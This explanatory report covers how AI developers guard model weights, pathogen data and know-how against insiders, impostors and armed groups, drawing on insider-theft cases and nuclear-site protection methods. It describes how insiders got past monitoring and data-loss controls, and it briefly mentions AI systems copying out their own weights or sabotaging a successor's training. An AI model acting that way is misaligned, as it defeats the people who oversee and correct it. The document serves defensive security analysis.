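# Securing stockpiles of dangerous AI capabilities against insiders and armed groups

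## What is being guarded, and from whom?

AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI hold files, datasets and know-how that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks on a large scale. Protecting these holdings is partly a matter of ordinary computer security. It also resembles the older problem of guarding nuclear material, nerve agents or an intelligence service's hacking tools, where the threats include the store's own staff, outsiders posing as staff, and small armed groups.

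A large AI model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called the model weights. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts these numbers until the output becomes useful. Customers normally don't have access to the file. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, so the developer can build in refusals, log requests and close accounts. Someone who has the file can use the model without these controls.

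### The contents of the stockpile

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, identifies the weights as the asset to protect first. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and a thief who copies the finished weights avoids that expense and doesn't need the data or research behind them. The thief's remaining needs are modest by comparison. They are the architecture (the layout of the calculation that uses the weights), which an expert might infer from the weights, and computers to run the model. RAND put the running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. That figure somewhat understates the difficulty for a small group, because a frontier model fills terabytes and will not load on a laptop. The group would have to rent a bank of data-centre chips or pass the file to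 someone who has one.

Built-in safeguards offer little protection after a theft. Many are part of the model's weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that anyone who has the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. A thief also has no brand, licence or customers to lose, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates stolen weights as similar in risk to weights a developer publishes, but potentially without any of the mitigations.

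Developers also make versions of their models without the public version's refusals or filters. These safeguards-off models (the industry calls them "helpful-only") have a legitimate purpose, because testers can't measure how much a model could help a criminal if it refuses. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent trial in which Anthropic used such a version of its Claude Mythos Preview to measure how far the model helped people with virology protocols. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally in late February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model.

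A dishonest employee can misuse a model that has no safeguards without stealing it, because a login gives access to it on the developer's computers. The employee still needs the skill to act on the model's answers, as well as physical materials such as a pathogen and a laboratory. Delaney and colleagues therefore measure the danger by uplift, which is how much the internal model adds to what anyone could get from public models and other sources. They count negligible uplift as evidence that the risk from insiders is low.

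Testing also produces hazardous documents. To find out whether a model can assist with a weapon, evaluators write difficult questions and collect expert answers. A thief who stole the set would have a guide to what specialists consider important, and could use it without a computer. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, asks developers to publish one sample question from each test but to black out details such as the name of the virus. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, sorts such content into three tiers and requires extra vetting for access to the most restricted one, even for biosecurity evaluators.

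Datasets pose a different hazard because they can turn a model that was not dangerous into one that is. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. BDL-4 covers data from which a model could learn what makes a virus with pandemic potential spread faster, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains. Their evidence comes from two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, which did worse on virus-related tests when their developers left certain virus data out of the training set. A thief with BDL-4 data would still need a model to train, people who know how to train it and then a laboratory, but Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data is the scarce ingredient, and so the best thing to secure, because computing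 power and code are now widely accessible. They present the levels as hypotheses. Some models already predict viral fitness from plain genetic sequences, and if that approach generalises, guarding the richer laboratory data would achieve less than intended.

The rest of the stockpile is algorithmic insights, meaning know-how that materially improves AI systems and can travel in code, documents, conversation or memory. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen training method is useful only to someone who has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, or who has a buyer with those resources.

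### How these assets differ from weapons

A stock check can reveal a missing warhead, but it is almost useless for detecting the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place and working. Biological agents fall somewhere in between, since a person can grow a culture from a sample too small for its loss to show up in a stock check. Defenders of weights therefore have to monitor data leaving the network, and the size of the file helps them because terabytes take time to transfer. RAND treats this size as one reason why weights are easier to protect than an architecture, which an engineer can memorise. The same study also lists the extra, less secure copies of sensitive data that organisations tend to accumulate as a route of attack.

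Police can end the danger from a stolen rifle by recovering it, but recovering a copied file doesn't show that no other copies exist. Those guarding model weights therefore can't fall back on pursuit and recovery when security fails, as a weapons store can. RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two statements are compatible only if a leak doesn't count as a theft, but the distinction hardly matters to the defender, who can't reverse either one.

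Most warheads sit in storage for years and few people handle them, whereas model weights are in use all day. RAND considers five settings in which a developer must protect the weights: training, research, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation on another organisation's machines. Customers expect the public service to be available at any hour, so the developer cannot put the file in a vault. However, most tasks require only answers from the model, and very few require a person to read the whole file, so a developer can let thousands of people use the weights while almost nobody is able to copy them.

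Weights also lose their value to a thief over time, unlike plutonium. A model may be uniquely capable for a while, but then competitors match it, including some that publish their weights for anyone to download. The danger remains, and may well grow, but guarding one copy no longer reduces it. A defence that only delays theft is therefore worth more here than at a nuclear site. By the time competitors catch up, though, the developer has usually built its next model, which also needs guarding.

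### The people who might take or misuse them

An insider is someone with authorised access who steals, misuses or sabotages what the organisation holds, or who helps others do so, willingly or under pressure. According to Delaney and colleagues, insiders act out of personal grievance or misguided ideology, or to carry out espionage and sabotage for a foreign power.

An insider who steals has to move something out of the place where it is meant to stay, which security engineers call exfiltration. A large transfer crosses boundaries that defenders can monitor or narrow. An insider who misuses legitimate access doesn't need to make such a transfer. A researcher with permission to query a model without safeguards can ask it for help with a weapon and take the answer home in a notebook, even if every measure against copying the weights works perfectly. Only limiting who may use the model and monitoring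 what they ask it can address this threat. Delaney and colleagues also list malicious modification, in which an insider tampers with a model or with the training of its successor.

A coerced insider has the same access as a willing one, but may have been entirely honest when the company hired them. A background check would then have found nothing, because the threat came later and from outside the company. This is a good reason to treat extortion separately from bribery, as RAND does in its list of attack routes.

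The impostor is someone who passes as an authorised person. This may be a hacker with an employee's password, a spy whom another organisation has helped through a job interview (RAND calls this "candidate placement"), or a customer who poses as a vetted scientist to get a less restricted model. Defences against insiders also help against impostors because, as RAND notes, reducing what an employee can do also reduces what someone impersonating that employee can do.

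A small armed group can force its way into a building and take equipment, an attack that RAND lists separately from "military takeover". The group could also coerce an engineer into logging in, or it may not need force at all if someone on the staff is helping. Defences that consider each kind of adversary separately will miss such combinations, and Delaney and colleagues want developers to test their security against insiders who have powerful partners outside.

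AI systems may also act as insiders, for instance by trying to copy out their own weights or sabotage the training of the next model.

### RAND's grades of attacker and defence

To decide how much protection is enough, a developer needs to estimate what attackers can do. RAND interviewed 32 experts, searched for documented attacks and compiled 38 routes someone might use to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. Most exploit familiar computer security problems, such as unpatched software and exposed passwords. Others involve bribery, tampering with suppliers' products or physical entry. RAND then defined five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each grade. The figures below, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, are rough upper limits for a single operation.

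| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
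| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop the attacker grade of the same number. RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND's claims are weaker for the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, while an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the top operations of leading states.

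RAND's scheme first includes insiders at OC3. SL2 consists mainly of the industry's current best practice, applied thoroughly, and RAND says that SL2 does not address insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still have no planned defence against its own staff.

RAND groups a resentful researcher with a terrorist organisation in OC3 because a robust defence against either requires a comparable level of investment. The defensive measures overlap only in part, so the SL3 benchmark includes the measures for every actor in the group. This is a sensible way to plan a budget but a poor guide to whether a particular site could repel a particular attack, because OC3 is defined by the number of security professionals, the time and the money available to an attacker, with no mention of guns, vehicles or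 explosives.

The evidence for this part of the scheme is also weaker than the grades suggest. RAND's list of interviewees includes two specialists in insider threats but nobody described as a specialist in defending buildings against armed attack. The experts largely agreed about digital break-ins but disagreed widely about physical entry and human intelligence, the routes that matter most for armed groups and recruited staff. They agreed, though, that insiders are a significant source of risk.

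The grade also fits some insiders badly. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service can draw on that service's money and expertise, so they belong with OC4 or OC5 more than with a disgruntled colleague. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company conceded that defending against "sophisticated insiders" would take more security investment than it had yet made.

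Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since written a separate standard for RAND's top level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with AI companies and government specialists. Version 0.1 (March 2026) is a preliminary draft, and adoption is voluntary. It concentrates on work that developers must begin years ahead to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

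## What have insiders taken from AI companies and from stores of cyber weapons?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of model weights. Two insider cases have since gone through American courts, one at Google and one at OpenAI, and neither involves weights. No one has reported that the people who used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation in 2026 obtained its weights.

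Model weights from Meta and Mistral leaked through people the developers had trusted. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that it was an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

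Nobody is known to have broken into a network in either case. The recipients got the files with permission, and whoever leaked them broke the terms of access. The leaker is still an insider, even if they work for another organisation. A developer that shares weights therefore makes every recipient's staff potential insiders, without having hired or vetted any of them.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

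Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres where the company trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one computer. According to trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that prosecutors classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

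Google had data loss prevention software meant to stop this by scanning what left its network for confidential material. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, the original indictment alleged that Ding evaded the software by copying text into a note-taking application and uploading the notes as PDFs. The software apparently could not recognise the contents of a Google file once they were in a different format.

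Google could also have noticed what Ding was doing outside the office. Within a month of his first upload, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. He then spent almost five months in China, where he attended meetings to raise money for the start-up. By May 2023 he had founded his own company. In December another Google employee scanned his badge at an office entrance in the United States while he was in China.

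According to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, Google heard in late December 2023 that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Its security staff then reviewed the camera footage and saw the colleague with the badge. That was 19 months after the first upload, and Ding had already downloaded the documents to his own computer. The footage helped confirm Google's suspicion, but nobody had been comparing it with the badge records before then.

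In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient for the offence (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

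If the judge is right that Ding was an ambitious businessman when he copied the files, a security team looking for foreign agents might have missed him. The documents described how to build a supercomputer, but he still had to find investors to pay for one.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

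According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

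The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded Alfozan nearby. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports a half-dozen occasions in September, while *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports ten different days. He had no authority to use the room. OpenAI installed a camera there, and on 5 October it filmed him entering and looking behind the television. That day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. OpenAI says it also used its own models to work out where the device had come from. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

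The complaint also alleges that Alfozan had asked one of OpenAI's internal AI tools where executives and outside partners held their meetings. Gioino puts the questions about six weeks before the device was installed. Logs of them later helped the FBI, but it isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed them earlier. The company had not answered that question when her article appeared. With an assistant that can search a company's calendars, an employee can learn things he would once have had to ask a colleague, who might have wondered why he wanted to know.

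OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (CBS News, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*). This was OpenAI's own early assessment, made while the FBI was still investigating, but no later account from prosecutors contradicts it.

OpenAI's specialists could not recover any files from the device's memory card, so at first nobody could show that it had captured a conversation. Prosecutors have since said that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of audio, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the *Financial Times*. They allege that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including one with a foreign government.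 The article also says that staff found the device in a routine check. If the prosecutors are right, staff found that device after two days, but weeks too late to prevent the earlier recordings.

Alfozan's motive is in dispute. In October prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project. They left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both, as The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports. His lawyers call him an overly curious tinkerer. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October but ordered his release in late November, after prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. The terms include a $1 million bond and a GPS ankle monitor, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge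 orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, though prosecutors have not so far charged him with stealing it. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### Stolen hacking tools

AI companies are young, so their record of insider theft is short. Intelligence agencies have been losing digital weapons for longer. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in someone else's software, and a thief can copy and use it much as they could a file of model weights. No repair can disarm a stolen model, but a software company can make a stolen exploit useless against any computer that installs a fix for the flaw.

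Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. Managers moved him to another branch after he feuded with a colleague in early 2016, and he used his administrator rights to restore his access to a project he had lost. The managers noticed, warned him and took administrator rights away from the developers, but Schulte had left an administrator session open on one server. On 20 April 2016 he used it to copy the unit's archive of tools from the backups, then deleted log files to hide what he had done. He resigned that November. The CIA learned of the theft in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material under the name Vault 7.

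The agency's WikiLeaks Task Force reviewed the loss in October 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version of its report in 2020. The Task Force found that users shared administrator passwords, that the unit had no effective controls on removable drives, and that most of its sensitive cyber weapons were not compartmented, so staff could reach tools their work didn't require. Old data stayed available to users indefinitely. User activity on the network wasn't monitored, so the Task Force could only estimate that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It blamed the unit for putting building weapons ahead of securing its own systems.

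Schulte's first jury could not agree on the main charges, but a second convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, a term that also covered possession of child sexual abuse images. Prosecutors said he acted out of spite towards his employer. Unlike Google in Ding's case, his managers saw a clear warning and responded within days, but they didn't verify that his privileges had been removed.

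The National Security Agency (NSA) suffered a loss with far worse consequences. In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting the agency's hacking tools online. Nobody has publicly established where the group got them. An insider could have supplied them, or hackers could have found them on a computer the NSA was using for an operation. Two insiders, a contractor named Harold Martin and a developer of hacking tools named Nghia Hoang Pho, took classified material home in those years. Both went to prison, but prosecutors charged neither with supplying the Shadow Brokers. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used variants of some of the same tools months before the first post, and suggested that the group might have reconstructed them from an NSA attack it had observed. An agency that uses a digital weapon therefore risks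 giving the target a copy, even if no insider leaks it.

In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. That May, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. NotPetya followed in June, spreading from a Ukrainian accounting program, and the White House later put its damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya used stolen passwords as well as EternalBlue to move between computers, so the leak doesn't account for all of that damage.

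The American and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Both attacks used EternalBlue, which the attackers could download without having to steal it from the NSA. The first mass attack came within a month of EternalBlue appearing online.

Peter Williams, the most senior insider of the group, was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the United States and its allies. From 2022 to 2025 he took at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, which promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison. L3Harris put its loss at $35 million.

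Trenchant learned in October 2024 that one of its products had reached an unauthorised broker. It assigned Williams to investigate the leak, and he kept selling until 2025. His position gave him wide access to the company's network and authority over the people most likely to catch him.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Role | Motive | What was taken | Time to discovery | How it came to light | Missing control |
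|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Software engineer | His own start-up | Over 2,000 pages on AI supercomputers | 19 months | Google heard of his pitch to investors | Detection of confidential text in a new format; routine comparison of badge and camera records |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Engineer | Disputed | Recordings of meetings | Two days for the device, up to three weeks for the recordings | Routine check of a room | A camera and effective entry control at the conference room |
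| Schulte, CIA | Developer with administrator rights | Grievance | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes of tools and documents | Almost 11 months | WikiLeaks published the files | Monitoring of users; compartmentation; proof that revoked access had ended |
| Shadow Brokers, NSA | Unknown | Unknown | Hacking tools | Not public | The group posted the tools | Unknown, because the route is unknown |
| Williams, L3Harris Trenchant | General manager | Money | At least eight exploit components | About two years | A product turned up with a broker | A second person's approval for copying; an independent investigator |

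In the three proven insider thefts, all the thieves had permission to be on the network, and two had unusually wide powers over it. Stronger defenses against outsiders would not have stopped any of them. Their motives varied more, and only Williams is known to have sold directly to a buyer in a hostile state. Limits on what any employee can copy would have applied to all three men, whatever their motives.

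The fifth and sixth columns may mislead, because the table can include only thefts that somebody discovered. Ding advertised his plans at a conference, WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers published what they had, and one of Williams's products surfaced on the market. The table would miss a thief who drew less attention. The CIA's Task Force wrote that if Schulte's files had gone to a hostile state instead of WikiLeaks, the agency might still not know about the loss. Companies can also dismiss a dishonest employee without telling anyone. The average time to discovery is therefore probably longer than these cases suggest, and nobody can determine from them how often insiders steal or which controls have deterred them.

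The same caution applies to the absence of a documented theft of model weights. A thief who ran a stolen model privately would have no reason to announce it. The large size of the file makes theft easier to detect only if the company measures what leaves its network. The CIA estimated that Schulte took as much as 34 terabytes, and the agency noticed nothing until the files were on the internet.

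## How do weapons stores stop an armed group, and how often has it worked?

Joshua Schulte copied the CIA's files without anyone noticing. An armed group that breaks into a building can't count on going unnoticed, so it has to take what it came for and leave before enough guards arrive to stop it. People who protect nuclear material have studied this problem for about half a century, and they divide defense into detection, delay and response.

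### Detection, delay and response

Detection means finding out that an attack has begun. A sensor can't do this alone, because a deer can set off the same alarm as an intruder. Somebody has to look at a camera or go and check, which leaves the guards less time to respond. Delay is whatever slows the attackers, such as fences, locked doors, thick walls and distance. Engineers rate barriers by how many seconds they hold attackers up, because they assume that people with the right tools will eventually get through anything. Response is the arrival of guards who can stop the attack.

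Barriers slow intruders down, but this helps the guards only after an alarm has sounded. If nobody is watching a fence, intruders can spend all night cutting through it. The alarm therefore has to sound while there are still enough barriers ahead of the intruders to hold them until the guards arrive.

Working at Sandia Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, turned this reasoning into a calculation that an engineer could do on a programmable pocket calculator. The result is the probability of interruption. In *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, the later version for personal computers, this is the chance that the guards arrive before the attackers have finished. The guards then have to win. The probability of neutralisation is the chance that guards who have arrived in time go on to kill, capture or drive off the attackers. *Evaluation of Physical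 Protection Systems*, a chapter from an international training course, defines the effectiveness of the whole system as the product of the two:

$P_E = P_I \times P_N$

Because the formula multiplies the two factors, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If guards arrive in time for 95 per cent of attacks but win only 20 per cent of their fights, the store's effectiveness is 0.19.

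### A worked example

Suppose attackers must cross a fence and open ground, break through a door, open a vault and carry off what they find. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | Time it takes | Chance of an alarm when attackers reach it | Time left in the raid at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 10 s | 0.5 | 360 s |
| Open ground | 20 s | no sensor | 350 s |
| Door | 60 s | 0.8 | 330 s |
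| Vault | 240 s | 0.9 | 270 s |
| Removal | 30 s | no sensor | 30 s |

If the guards need 300 seconds to arrive, an alarm at the fence or the door brings them in time, but an alarm at the vault brings them 30 seconds after the attackers have left. The guards are therefore too late only if the fence and door alarms both fail. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability of interruption is 0.9. If the guards win 80 per cent of the fights they reach in time, the store's effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

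If the guards instead need 340 seconds, the door alarm, like the vault alarm, sounds too late, because it leaves them only 330. Only the fence alarm gives them enough time, so the probability of interruption drops to 0.5 and effectiveness falls to 0.40. The chance that at least one of the three alarms will sound is still 0.99, but about half the time the guards will arrive at an empty vault.

Fifteen more seconds of delay at the door or the vault would restore the original 0.72, because the door alarm would again leave enough time to respond. Buying a perfect vault sensor would be a waste of money, and adding the delay to the open ground would not help because the attackers cross it before they reach the door alarm.

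Small differences in time can therefore cause large differences in outcome, and an average can hide them. If the guards take 300 seconds on half of all nights and 340 on the other half, their average is 320, for which the calculation gives an effectiveness of 0.72. The store's actual effectiveness over many nights would be 0.56, halfway between 0.72 for the 300-second nights and 0.40 for the 340-second nights. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency dealt with this by treating the inputs as ranges and running 5,000 trials of an assault on a hypothetical site (JAEA, 2014).

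The multiplication also assumes that the alarms fail independently. An accomplice who can switch off the whole alarm system breaks that assumption. In the example with guards who need 300 seconds, a one-in-five chance that the attackers have such help lowers effectiveness from 0.72 to 0.58. Attackers can also choose their route, so designers repeat the calculation for every plausible way in and judge the store by the worst result.

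The probability of neutralisation is the harder of the two to estimate. Engineers can time a guard's run or a saw going through a door, but they can't stage a real gunfight. Many use combat simulations instead, and Sandia explained these to South Korean specialists during the work covered by *Report on Project Action Sheet PP05 task 3*. The outcome also depends on what the law allows guards to do. In 2003 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that federal law generally prevented guards at American nuclear plants from having automatic weapons, although attackers might have them. State laws on deadly force varied, and New Hampshire's required guards to retreat if they safely could. In 7 of 80 reports on mock attacks, inspectors noted that guards had misunderstood or misapplied the guidance on when to shoot. Congress has since allowed the regulator to authorise heavier weapons.

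### Choosing the attackers to plan for

These numbers mean little without an assumption about who the attackers are. Ten people with explosives will get through a door faster than two people with a crowbar, and will be harder to defeat afterwards. A site's design basis threat is the official description of the attackers it must be able to defeat. Unlike RAND's grades of attacker, it specifies weapons, vehicles and explosives.

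The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its first design basis threat for power plants in the late 1970s. In 1993, terrorists attacked the World Trade Center with a vehicle bomb, and a driver forced his way into the grounds of a nuclear plant. The NRC then added a vehicle bomb to the threat. In 2003, after the attacks of September 11, it raised the number of attackers and expanded their weapons. The details are secret, but GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) gives the public outline, in which several well-trained and dedicated people attack with hand-carried weapons, helped by a knowledgeable insider who may or may not take an active part. Plants must also be ready for an assault by water, but not from the air.

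To draw up the 2003 version, NRC analysts read intelligence reports on terrorist attacks around the world. For each weapon or tactic, they asked what kind of group had used it, how often, whether a terrorist could buy it, and whether the country was at peace or in a civil war. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number because a bigger group would be more likely to give itself away while preparing. They also decided that several cells like those of September 11 would not necessarily all attack the same plant. Intelligence officials had no information contradicting these judgements, but they told GAO that the size of a future attack was uncertain and that there was little information about threats to nuclear plants.

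The analysts then showed a draft to the nuclear industry. Companies objected to including certain weapons, arguing that the defences would cost too much or that such attackers were the government's responsibility, and the analysts dropped some of those weapons from their recommendations. NRC officials said further study of the intelligence had changed the analysts' minds. GAO didn't dispute this, but it concluded that the process made it look as if the threat had been fitted to what the industry thought it could afford. The NRC's commissioners removed two more weapons, which the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use, because they judged it unreasonable to expect a private guard force to defend against them. The commissioners had no written criteria for what was reasonable, and NRC officials said detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion.

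The design basis threat, the attack a site must be able to defeat, has to be limited, since no company can be expected to repel an army. Since 1967, NRC rules have excused nuclear plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", which officials say was meant to cover a Cuban attack on Florida. Once the design basis threat is classified, it is easy to forget that a site that meets it can defeat only the attackers its regulator selected. If cost influenced that selection, stronger attackers remain a realistic possibility, and somebody else has to stop them.

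### Mock attacks

Calculations can be wrong about how guards behave, so regulators also stage attacks. In the NRC's force-on-force inspections, inspectors first tour the plant, study the guards' plan and play out attacks on a model of the site. They then write scenarios with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. During the exercise, mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor or its spent fuel, while the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides carry laser gear that registers hits. A second shift of guards with real ammunition protects the plant in the meantime.

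The NRC runs similar tests at two fuel plants that handle weapons-usable uranium, where the mock attackers may also try to steal it. Published results cover these fuel plants and the power reactors, so they give little direct evidence about warhead stores.

| Tests | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2001, plants recorded as using their normal defences | 35 evaluations | The attackers won at least once in 19 (54%) |
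| 1991–2001, plants recorded as using extra defences or training | 45 evaluations | The attackers won at least once in 10 (22%) |
| 2024 | 38 exercises | 34 effective, 4 indeterminate |
| 2025 | 33 exercises | 30 effective, 1 marginal, 2 ineffective |

The figures for the 1990s come from GAO's 2003 review of all 80 reports. The 2025 figures come from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, and the 2024 figures come from its previous annual report. An exercise is ineffective if the guards fail to protect the plant, marginal if they protect it only after the attackers have "destroyed" some of the equipment they were after, and indeterminate if a problem with the exercise leaves the outcome unclear. Between 2018 and 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year.

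Some of this apparently large improvement is probably real. After 2001 plants hired more guards and built more barriers, and the tests got harder in several ways. In the 1990s many of the mock attackers were off-duty guards or plant managers with no training in attack, and they usually carried rubber guns, so referees had to guess who had shot whom. The NRC official in charge told GAO that the tests had left out some of the capabilities attackers were officially assumed to have, because including them would have produced too many defeats and might have ended the programme.

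The comparison is rough because the older figures count an evaluation as a failure if the attackers won any of its several exercises, while the newer ones count each exercise separately. Even by the older method, at most two of the 18 inspections in 2025 would count as failures.

The 54 per cent figure may be too low. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the plant's security plan provided for, on average 80 per cent more, and that this was often missing from the reports. If he was right, at least seven of the 35 plants listed as using normal defences also had extra guards. The NRC objected that GAO was describing history and, in a separate response, that the audit misrepresented the high level of security its plants had since reached. GAO replied that it had looked at the old tests because the NRC had suspended them in 2001 and had not yet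 replaced them with a permanent programme.

### What an announced test can measure

Nuclear plants in the 1990s had up to 12 months' notice of a mock attack. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* (2003) gives the reasons as safety and logistics, chiefly the need to organise two sets of guards. These are good reasons, since guards with loaded rifles could otherwise mistake an exercise for a real attack.

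GAO found that managers could use the notice to add guards and fences for the test and remove them afterwards, because the additions weren't part of the plan that the NRC enforced. The NRC banned this in November 2000. The Department of Energy, which owns the American weapons plants, also gave up to a year's notice, but it allowed upgrades before a test only if the site then kept them. It tested every year, while the NRC had tested about once every eight years, and the department's mock attackers trained in offensive tactics.

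A mock attack is a less reliable test when the guards know the plan in advance than when they know only the date. In 2003, guards at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee defeated four mock attacks, though computer simulations had predicted they would lose two. The Energy Department's inspector general later reported that two of the guards had seen the simulated scenarios beforehand. GAO watched an NRC test in which a lapse in secrecy may have helped the defenders in the same way.

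According to a background paper by the NRC, the plant's managers currently receive the approved scenario about two weeks before the exercise so that they can prepare referees and simulations. They can also challenge parts they think are unrealistic. The guards being tested aren't supposed to know the plan, so their colleagues have to keep it secret.

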